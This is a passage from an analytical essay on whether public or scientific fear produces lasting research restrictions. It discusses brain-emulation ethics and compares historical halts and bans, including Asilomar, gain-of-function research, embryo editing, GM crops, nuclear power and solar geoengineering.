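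A moratorium could also delay medical research and some of the evidence that would show whether the moratorium was necessary. Metzinger's defenders can rightly reply that scientists can still study consciousness in people and animals, but studying living brains may never settle whether a computer can feel.

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed rules for the research rather than a halt to it. He suggested that researchers should assume an emulated animal can feel whatever the real animal can, and treat it accordingly. For example, they should not perform an experiment on an emulated mouse if it would be too cruel to perform on a living one. He also thought emulation could reduce suffering, because researchers could block an emulation's pain without the side effects of a drug, and emulations might eventually replace many laboratory animals.

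Sandberg's rule is easier to apply than Metzinger's because laboratories already have standards for animals. But blocking pain requires knowing which activity in the model produces it. An early emulation with faulty wiring might suffer in ways that no real mouse does and be unable to show it. The rule also allows whatever the standards for real animals allow, including a good deal of pain when the scientific reason is strong enough.

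Human emulations raise harder questions about consent. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The donors consented, but Emma could not because she did not exist yet. She starts as an average of many brains and barely works. The engineers adjust her by trial and error through the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, and she passes through something like dreaming or psychosis along the way. Once she can think coherently, they secretly test her in virtual environments to see whether she is safe.

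The length of Emma's ordeal is hard to reconcile with current estimates of the computing power emulation requires. The 2026 memo estimates that the world's AI chips could run 2,000 emulations. Even at five times human speed, these would together need a century to live through a million years. An emulation project with resources like today's could not make that many mistakes. But even one year of psychosis would seriously harm a person, so the ethical problem remains.

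Bradley and Saad mainly worry about how developers would keep Emma safe for humans, such as by confining her, watching her and changing her goals. If Emma's interests count morally, many of these methods could wrong her. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems, but unlike Metzinger, they set no date. They do not claim that these problems are impossible to resolve.

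People who fear losing control of an emulation will want it locked up, monitored and altered if it misbehaves. But the more thoroughly a company does this, the stronger the ethical case against creating the emulation at all, so the public becomes harder to reassure. Both concerns would be much easier to address with a system that nobody has reason to think can suffer, which is an argument for building other kinds of AI instead.

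Some supporters of brain emulation have ethical concerns as well. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the research, is writing an ethics framework that covers informed consent and fair access. In its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), it also considers whether an emulation might behave exactly like a patient but experience nothing. Such an emulation could not suffer, so Metzinger would have no reason to object to it. But a patient who had agreed to a destructive scan to survive would be dead, and the family might not realize it, because the emulation would say the operation had worked.

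## Pauses that scientists began

The fifth premise is that fear leads to restrictions, and the sixth is that those restrictions cover the research and last. The closest precedents come from biology, where scientists have several times since 1974 asked one another to stop experiments that frightened them. Governments and one city council have added their own restrictions.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students wanted to see whether SV40 genes would multiply in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When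 Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that the people planning such experiments were slow to see the danger because most had trained as biochemists or molecular biologists and did not know the routines that microbiologists use to avoid infecting themselves.

Splicing soon became much easier. In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy gave the task to Berg. His committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, the committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself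 in bacteria. The signatories feared that altered *E. coli* might escape and pass the new genes to other bacteria in people, animals or plants. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because hardly any experimental data existed.

They wanted the halt to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and an international meeting early the next year to discuss both.

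The scientists at that meeting ended the halt on 27 February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that the halt was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words. Berg had organised the halt and there were no inspectors, so the claim means only that no violation came to light. But some direct evidence of compliance comes from Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, who wrote to the signatories that he would stop his ongoing experiments of the first type.

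The meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, drew about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructs the debate from tapes and interviews. He became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and later issued the rules that followed. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the halt to end without the strict categories of risk that one working group proposed. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, argued for "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This gave the participants a way to restart work before they knew how dangerous it was.

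On the last morning, Brenner asked for a show of hands on the statement that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". An overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people voted against the full provisional statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the letter.

The NIH adopted that statement as interim rules almost at once and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines sorted experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. A second scale covered biological containment. At its middle level, EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the lab. The guidelines also banned some experiments.

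The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA at first bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress. The NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially in December 1978. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 percent of studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with a colleague in 1981 to make the guidelines a voluntary code. The next year, the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

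The halt lasted seven months, but most researchers did not regain something like normal freedom until seven years after the letter. In 1978, while the restrictions were still in force, the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert wanted to clone the human insulin gene. This required the highest containment, so his team took the experiment to Porton Down, a government laboratory in England. A rival group working with the new company Genentech assembled the gene chemically, which the rules restricted much less, and got bacteria to make human insulin that year. The restrictions changed where and how people did the work, and may have affected who finished first, but they did not prevent scientists from producing human insulin in bacteria.

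Berg counts hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments in the three decades after Asilomar, with no documented harm to public health. That record suggests the early fears were exaggerated, though the scientists of 1974 could not have known it. Each year without an accident also strengthened the case for relaxing the restrictions.

### The halt in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The public had almost no part in the 1974 halt but played a much larger one in Cambridge, where Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work. Residents filled City Hall for the city council's first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium and set up a board of nine citizens to study the hazards.

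Accounts differ about how much research the council stopped. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA research. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), which a group of activist scientists published within months of the vote, says it covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 containment and that less restricted work continued at Harvard and MIT. The activists' version is more credible because they wanted a wider moratorium and had no reason to make this one look narrow. Since Harvard's new laboratory was still only a plan, some of the experiments the council halted could not yet have begun there.

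The Crimson's articles also differ on whether the council extended the moratorium by three months or four. Four months fits the other dates, because seven months from 7 July 1976 is 7 February 1977, the day the council replaced the moratorium with a permanent law. The citizens' board had reported in December that the research could go ahead with extra precautions. Mayor Alfred Vellucci instead proposed a complete ban, which failed, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The council then passed the law 9 to 0.

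The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including people without federal money. Laboratories had to test their altered organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to check whether any were living in their workers' intestines. The city could fine violators 200 dollars a day and close their laboratories. The council also banned the riskiest experiments, those that needed more containment than P3 with EK2 bacteria, while making the remaining work more secure legally.

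Cambridge's strict law plainly did not drive the industry out. In 1980 the Swiss-based firm Biogen announced plans to research and manufacture recombinant DNA products in East Cambridge, and McKibben (1980) reported that the council had revived the citizens' board to consider manufacturing. Fifty years after the original debate, Cambridge Day credited it with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. That probably gives the council too much credit, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

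Cambridge supports the fifth premise better than any other case here, because public alarm led directly to a legally backed halt. It supports the sixth much less, because nine citizens, none of them a working researcher, studied the subject for a few months and decided to let most of the research resume.

### Whether Asilomar forestalled outside regulation

Some critics think the scientists paused to keep control of the rules, and there is good evidence that they wanted that control. Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by reminding participants that they had nobody else to turn to if they failed to agree. On the third evening, lawyers described what might happen if a laboratory worker fell ill and sued, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up in charge. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite. Berg later acknowledged that participants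 had a stake in not leaving the rules "to be set by others".

They also gave outsiders little say. Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part in the decision, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, the historian Luis Campos described three competing views of Asilomar: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist exercise that shut others out.

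But the scientists were willing to accept some government control. Their 1974 letter asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. Peterson finds that by then researchers broadly agreed that the public would trust the work only if scientists accepted some explicit government regulation. They seem to have wanted rules from an agency that understood and paid for their research, with themselves as its advisers.

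The halt did not keep legislators out at first. Publicity from it helped bring on years of hearings. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977, including one that would have stopped all the research pending a risk assessment. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created a commission like the ones that regulated atomic energy. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after what Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) calls "furious lobbying" by biologists, including Norton Zinder, who had signed the letter calling for the halt.

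Asilomar may have helped prevent a federal law by giving legislators an alternative that already worked. Lobbying, quarrels between committee chairmen and the lack of any accident also helped, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The objection still matters for the fifth premise, because researchers who respond to fear before legislators do can offer the public a temporary halt followed by rules that researchers can accept. Legislators may then see less need for a ban.

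### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread between people. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that someone would copy it to use as a weapon.

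On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended it while governments and the World Health Organization worked on safety guidance, and ended it on 23 January 2013. Researchers in countries that had settled their rules could then resume, but those with American funding had to wait for the US government to finish its own. The pause covered only new experiments, and both teams published their existing results, including the most disputed information, while it was in force in mid-2012.

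The next halt came from a funder, the US government. After government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples in 2014, the White House announced on 17 October that it would stop paying for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. By early 2019 reviewers had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka, the researchers whose experiments had started the dispute.

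Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, acknowledge that the funding moratorium and the laboratory accidents seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but argue from the early history of the NIH guidelines that self-regulation is feasible. The flu researchers did keep their promise to pause, and for six times as long as they had first offered. But they could not persuade everyone else that the question was settled, and the government stopped much of the work less than two years after they resumed it.

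The question reopened after the COVID-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory accident. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). According to the order, dangerous gain-of-function research could cause "widespread mortality". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that the order called for guidance to end federal funding of such research immediately. The White House science office also had 120 days to revise or replace a policy that was due to take effect the day after the order was signed.

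In July 2025 *Science* reported that the NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, some of them on tuberculosis. The 120 days ran out on 2 September without a new policy, so researchers still had no settled definition of what the halt covered. An unclear halt can stop more work than a clear ban, because cautious universities and funders avoid anything it might cover. The uncertainty also gives everyone affected a reason to press for an early decision.

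### Heritable genome editing

A change to the DNA of a human embryo can pass to that person's descendants. After CRISPR made such editing cheap and fairly precise, an international summit chaired by David Baltimore met in Washington in December 2015. The organisers feared unintended damage to children and their descendants, and the use of editing for enhancement. They declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and effective enough and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratory research on embryos could continue.

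Berg had doubted in 2004 that another Asilomar could settle questions like this one. Recombinant DNA had raised a safety question that experiments could help answer, whereas people disagree about inherited genetic changes on religious and ethical grounds. The 2015 statement was also hard to put into practice, because nobody had the authority to decide when society had reached broad agreement or to punish a scientist who went ahead without it.

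In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice. Fear and outrage led China to make implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, but only after he had broken a weaker restriction.

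In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. No global moratorium followed. In May 2025, three organisations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium. Their members mostly treat patients who are already alive, so they would give up little and would protect their own field from another scandal like He Jiankui's.

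Some entrepreneurs, however, are pursuing research on embryo editing. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised about 30 million dollars to study whether the technique can be made safe. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. US law has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos since the end of 2015, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. If it did work there, the US restriction would have displaced the research instead of stopping it.

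He Jiankui's experiment is still the only well-documented breach that led to births, although many laboratories have the necessary skills. The norm has probably prevented a good deal of experimentation, but some investors still see a future for the technology.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet, and researchers who study the problem think it will take at least a decade.

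In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules found in normal life, might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Viruses and other natural predators might not attack it either. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Some of the signatories, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working toward mirror cells and gave up that goal.

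They did not object to individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists discussed the warning at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025 and at other conferences that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. These recommendations had no legal force.

Of the four interventions, the one on mirror life came at the earliest stage of research. It is also the least tested, because a promise not to build something is easy to keep while nobody knows how to build it. The promise will be harder to keep if research on mirror molecules makes a whole mirror cell feasible and a company or government sees a use for one.

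### Why the halts held, and why they ended

| Halt | Began | Condition for ending it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or containment | Work resumed after 7 months |
| Cambridge | July 1976 | Review by a citizens' board | Most work resumed after 7 months |
| H5N1 transmission | January 2012 | Safety rules and public discussion | Work resumed after 12 months |
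| US funding pause | October 2014 | A new federal policy | Work resumed after 38 months |
| Heritable editing | December 2015 | Safety and broad social agreement | Known breach in 2018, norm continues |
| Mirror organisms | December 2024 | Compelling evidence of safety | Open-ended |

The early halts were easier to keep because few scientists worked in those fields. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" did recombinant DNA work in 1975, and that cheap, widely available tools make another Asilomar hard to imagine. The flu pause also depended on a small group who knew one another. In such a field, a scientist who breaks a pause risks alienating the colleagues who review his papers and grant applications. Many more people could use genome editing, and one determined scientist was enough to break the norm. Few laboratories can work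 toward a mirror cell, but that halt is too recent to prove anything, so the comparison rests mainly on the other three cases.

The scientists also gave up little. Berg's committee deferred two types of experiment and left the rest of molecular biology alone. The flu researchers could go on studying flu, and genome editors could go on treating adults and experimenting on embryos in dishes. Each group protected a large, useful field by setting aside a small part of it. This helps explain why so many cooperated, but it also makes the halts poor evidence of what happens when fear threatens a whole field.

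An agreed condition for resuming work probably mattered too, because people stop more willingly if they expect to start again. That expectation also limits what a halt can achieve. The four halts that ended all did so when somebody produced a set of rules, even though important disagreements about the danger remained. The two without a clear way to end have lasted as norms, but one has already been seriously breached and the other forbids something that nobody can do.

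Six halts are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the recombinant DNA and H5N1 pauses had all three advantages. The six cases do show that restrictions can follow quickly from fear of an accident that has not happened. In most of them, though, the scientists' own fear mattered first. Ordinary citizens started only the Cambridge halt, and their council refused to make it a complete ban.

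## Technologies restricted after public opposition

In the next five cases, most of the pressure came from voters, religious groups, campaigners, shoppers and governments. Fear was rarely their only motive. Some people thought the technology was wrong even if it was safe, and others had money to gain or lose.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute announced that they had cloned a sheep from a cell of an adult ewe. They had removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with an udder cell and placed the embryo in a surrogate mother. They got one live lamb, Dolly, from 277 fused eggs. Reproductive cloning of a human would produce a child with nearly the same genes as an existing person. Therapeutic cloning begins the same way, but researchers take stem cells from the embryo after a few days and no child is born.

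Governments reacted quickly. On 4 March President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked privately funded scientists to hold off. European countries began signing a Council of Europe protocol against reproductive cloning in January 1998, and it took effect in 2001. In November 2001 a British court found that the country's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament passed a ban in less than three weeks. Dozens of countries now have bans. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2001 and 2003, but the United States has no federal ban because senators could not agree about therapeutic cloning.

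The same disagreement prevented a binding United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning, because some countries insisted that it also cover therapeutic cloning. On 8 March 2005, after four years of talks, the General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration that called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) reports a vote of 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent, which means that only 44 percent of members voted for it. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Britain, China, France and India all voted against the declaration even though they opposed reproductive cloning. Singapore's representative said countries were still unanimous that reproductive cloning should be banned.

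No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed one in December 2002 but never let independent scientists test the child. Bans on human cloning are probably part of the reason, but the method is also dangerous. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys from fetal cells in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. The two monkeys they cloned from adult cells died soon after birth. A doctor who tried this with people would have to expect many miscarriages and infant deaths.

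Fear of such harm and moral conviction both supported the bans and are hard to separate. India's representative at the UN mentioned safety and ethics in the same sentence. If cloning became safe, however, objections based on human dignity would remain. Commercial interest in cloning people was weak, because most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm. Cloning continued where it had customers or medical uses. Companies clone cattle, horses and pets, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos.

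### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. Researchers first isolated human ones in 1998, from embryos a few days old. The procedure destroyed the embryos, and many religious conservatives considered this to be killing. Their objection was moral, so better safety precautions could not have answered it.

On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines (populations of cells grown from a single embryo) that already existed. His administration counted more than 60, but only about 21 became available to researchers. Scientists could still use other money to work on newer lines, but many had to buy duplicate equipment to keep that work separate from their federal projects. President Obama lifted the limit on 9 March 2009. An older rule, which forbids federal spending on research that destroys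 embryos, stayed in force.

The funding pause moved research to other funders. In November 2004, 59 percent of California voters approved three billion dollars in state bonds for stem-cell research. That was about 300 million dollars a year for ten years, when the National Institutes of Health was spending around 40 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. Lawsuits blocked the bonds until 2007, so the money did not immediately replace the missing federal grants. The vote also created an agency that lasted beyond its original purpose. In 2020, more than a decade after federal funding had resumed, Californians voted to give it another 5.5 billion dollars.

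Researchers also moved to a method that destroyed no embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. The next year his group and another in Wisconsin did the same with human cells. Some of Bush's supporters said the new method vindicated his policy.

The policy contributed little to Yamanaka's discovery, because he worked in Japan and had begun before Bush's announcement. He has said that discomfort with using embryos was one of his motives, so moral conviction may still have helped. But his method also depended on the research it was supposed to replace. He started with 24 genes, chosen mostly for their importance in embryonic stem cells, and found that four were enough. A complete ban on embryonic stem cell research might therefore have delayed his discovery.

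### Genetically modified crops

The first large shipments of genetically modified (GM) soya reached Europe in 1996. That March, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after officials had said for years that beef was safe. The disease had nothing to do with GM crops, but it left many Europeans unwilling to believe officials about food.

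The European Union stopped approving GM products without passing a law against them. *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government chronology, records no authorisations after October 1998. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would suspend new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain.

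Those five countries had 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision. But blocking a decision only produced a deadlock, after which the European Commission could approve the product itself, so the halt also depended on the Commission not acting. This explains why InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, attributes the blocked approvals to the five countries, the Commission or both.

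In *European Communities*, Howse and Horn (2009) describe the halt as a political decision to wait for a more rigorous system. The delay was harming foreign businesses, however. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU denied that any moratorium existed. The three countries grew 80 percent of the world's GM crops, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service.

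In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had halted approvals of biotech products from June 1999 to August 2003, as USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* reports. The halt continued after August 2003, which was when the WTO set up the panel. The panel found unjustified delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also ruled against six countries, which the National Agricultural Law Center lists, for restricting products that the EU had already approved without basing those restrictions on proper risk assessments.

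The halt ended on 19 May 2004, after about five and a half years. According to Scott, in *Euro GM moratorium ends*, the ministers had failed to agree on an insect-resistant sweetcorn called Bt11, so the Commission approved it. A week later its maker, Syngenta, decided not to sell it. *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all* (Times Higher Education, 2004) reports that the company said the food industry would not handle GM corn. Supermarkets had little reason to upset their customers, because the first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but shoppers could see no improvement in the food.

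Some opponents of genetically modified crops worried less about their own health than about large companies owning patents on seeds. Organic farmers wanted to keep the crops out of their fields, so there were commercial interests both for and against the technology.

Europe's formal halt on GM crops was temporary, but most of the continent still grows none. A 2015 law let EU member countries ban cultivation without showing that a crop was dangerous, and more than half of them banned it. The only GM crop grown in the EU is one kind of insect-resistant maize, nearly all in Spain and Portugal, though Europe imports large quantities of GM soya for animal feed. Farmers elsewhere now grow about 200 million hectares of GM crops, mostly in the Americas.

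Europe has been more willing to accept gene-edited plants, which often contain small changes and no DNA from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM rules applied to them. The EU adopted new rules on 17 June 2026. These entered into force on 16 July but, according to the European Commission, will not apply until 17 July 2028. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that officials will treat a plant like a conventional one if its genetic changes are limited and could have come from ordinary breeding. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

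Opponents kept some of the restrictions they had won. Plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the main traits of the first GM crops, cannot qualify for the easier treatment. Organic farmers cannot use any gene-edited plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti also note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no easier treatment for farm animals or microorganisms.

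Food companies refused to sell Syngenta's sweetcorn in 2004. In 2026, a coalition of 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed the new rules, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). ISAAA promotes crop biotechnology, so its enthusiasm is expected, but the coalition's support is a change from 2004.

### Nuclear power

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 led to a referendum in Italy on 8 and 9 November 1987. Between 72 and 81 percent of voters supported each of its three nuclear proposals: to end the government's power to overrule local authorities on where to build plants, to end payments to places that hosted them, and to stop the state electricity company from joining nuclear projects abroad. None of the proposals would have abolished nuclear power, but the government treated the result as a rejection of it and permanently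 closed the last two plants in 1990. A later government wanted to restart nuclear power, but about 94 percent of voters opposed this in June 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

Germany took more than two decades to phase out nuclear power. A government that included the Green Party agreed on the phase-out with the power companies in 2000. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the plants' lives in 2010, then reversed course after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and set a deadline of 2022. The loss of Russian gas delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023. Fear of accidents and radioactive waste was decisive, because the plants were already built and fairly cheap to run.

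Cost matters more than public opposition in explaining why some countries stopped building nuclear plants, but opposition can itself raise costs. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has collected cases of valuable technologies that people held back from using. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* claims that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry, and American companies were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

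AI Impacts is more convincing about what happens when construction slows. The cost of a new technology often follows a power law, C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where n is the total amount built so far and b measures how quickly builders learn. Each doubling of n cuts the cost by the same fraction. If that fraction were 20 percent, three doublings would roughly halve the cost. A country that builds no plants gives up those savings, which is part of why its next plant looks too expensive.

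Countries such as China, Russia and South Korea continued to build reactors. Reactors worldwide produced slightly more electricity in 2024 than in 2006, the previous record year, while total electricity production rose by more than half. Fear and cost together kept nuclear power from growing as fast as the rest of the electricity industry. Italy imports a good deal of electricity from France, where reactors generate most of the supply, so Italians still use some nuclear power.

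Several governments have recently moved to lift restrictions on nuclear power. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law phasing out nuclear power, and in October Italy's cabinet approved a bill to bring it back. In January 2026 the company that owned the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at another site, its first restart since the accident. Expensive gas, climate targets and rising demand for electricity have strengthened the case against the old restrictions. However, Taiwan closed its last working reactor in May 2025. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's nuclear exit a serious mistake in January 2026, but he could do little to reverse it because the owners of the closed plants were dismantling them.

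### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In the most discussed version, aircraft would spread tiny particles in the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 to $10 billion a year and produce global benefits worth $1 to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Those benefits are spread over every country, and a single large country would gain perhaps $10 billion a year, so any one government has much less incentive than the global total suggests.

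Scientists were the first to hold back geoengineering research. Before 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on it, partly because they feared that talk of a technical solution would weaken efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that geoengineering deserved study. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year on it.

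Outdoor geoengineering experiments met opposition from outside the field. In the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), Harvard researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, say it would have been the first outdoor experiment of its type. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a test flight from Kiruna after protests from environmental groups and the Saami, the region's Indigenous people. The flight would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles.

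Harvard researchers suspended SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment, in 2023 and ended it in March 2024. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* says that opposition had prevented the field tests. ETC Group (2024), which had campaigned against SCoPEx from the start, called the cancellation a victory. Harvard's announcement, *An Update on SCoPEx* by Shaw and Stock, does not give a reason. Opposition probably caused most of the delay, but other considerations may have affected the final decision.

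The experiment's two kilograms of particles could hardly harm anyone. Opponents feared what it might lead to, including changes in rainfall and an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Some also thought it wrong to manipulate the planet. AI Impacts notes that the argument about safety is circular, because opponents cite the lack of evidence that geoengineering is safe but also block small experiments that could provide some.

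*Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024) quotes the climate economist Gernot Wagner, who said that when responsible researchers give up, they leave more room for "irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas". The cancellation did not create such actors, since a start-up called Make Sunsets had already released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022, two years before Harvard's SCoPEx ended, but it left fewer careful experiments to compare with theirs.

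Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Violating Florida's ban can bring up to five years in prison. Many supporters of these laws believed the false theory that the trails behind aircraft contain secret chemicals, and that fear helped produce the laws.

Meanwhile, other funders began supporting this research. In May 2025 a British government agency announced 57 million pounds for research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. In one, researchers would use a balloon to expose mineral dust to the stratosphere, then bring the dust back down. That October the company Stardust Solutions raised 60 million dollars to develop its own reflective particles. A university team with an outside advisory committee has stopped, while Stardust, which has a commercial interest in deployment, has far more money than that team spent on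 its experiment.

### Comparing the cases

| Technology | Object of fear | Restriction | Countries | Duration | Displacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Harm to children, copied people | National bans, non-binding UN declaration | Dozens | Since the late 1990s | To animals and embryo research | No confirmed birth |
| Embryonic stem cells | Mostly a moral objection to destroying embryos | Funding pause for new cell lines | United States | 2001 to 2009 | To California, other countries and reprogrammed cells | Moved, with some delay |
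| GM crops | Harm to health and nature | Unofficial halt on approvals, later national bans on growing them | European Union | 1998 to 2004, national bans continue | To farms in other regions | Little cultivation in Europe, growth elsewhere |
| Nuclear power | Accidents, radiation and waste | Bans and closures | Italy, Germany and a few others | Italy since 1990, Germany since 2023 | To other countries, partly through imported electricity | Stopped in some countries, slowed worldwide |
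| Solar geoengineering | Side effects, weaker action on emissions | Cancelled experiments, state bans | United States and Sweden | SCoPEx from 2021 to 2024, state bans since 2024 | To British public funding and private companies | Outdoor research slowed |

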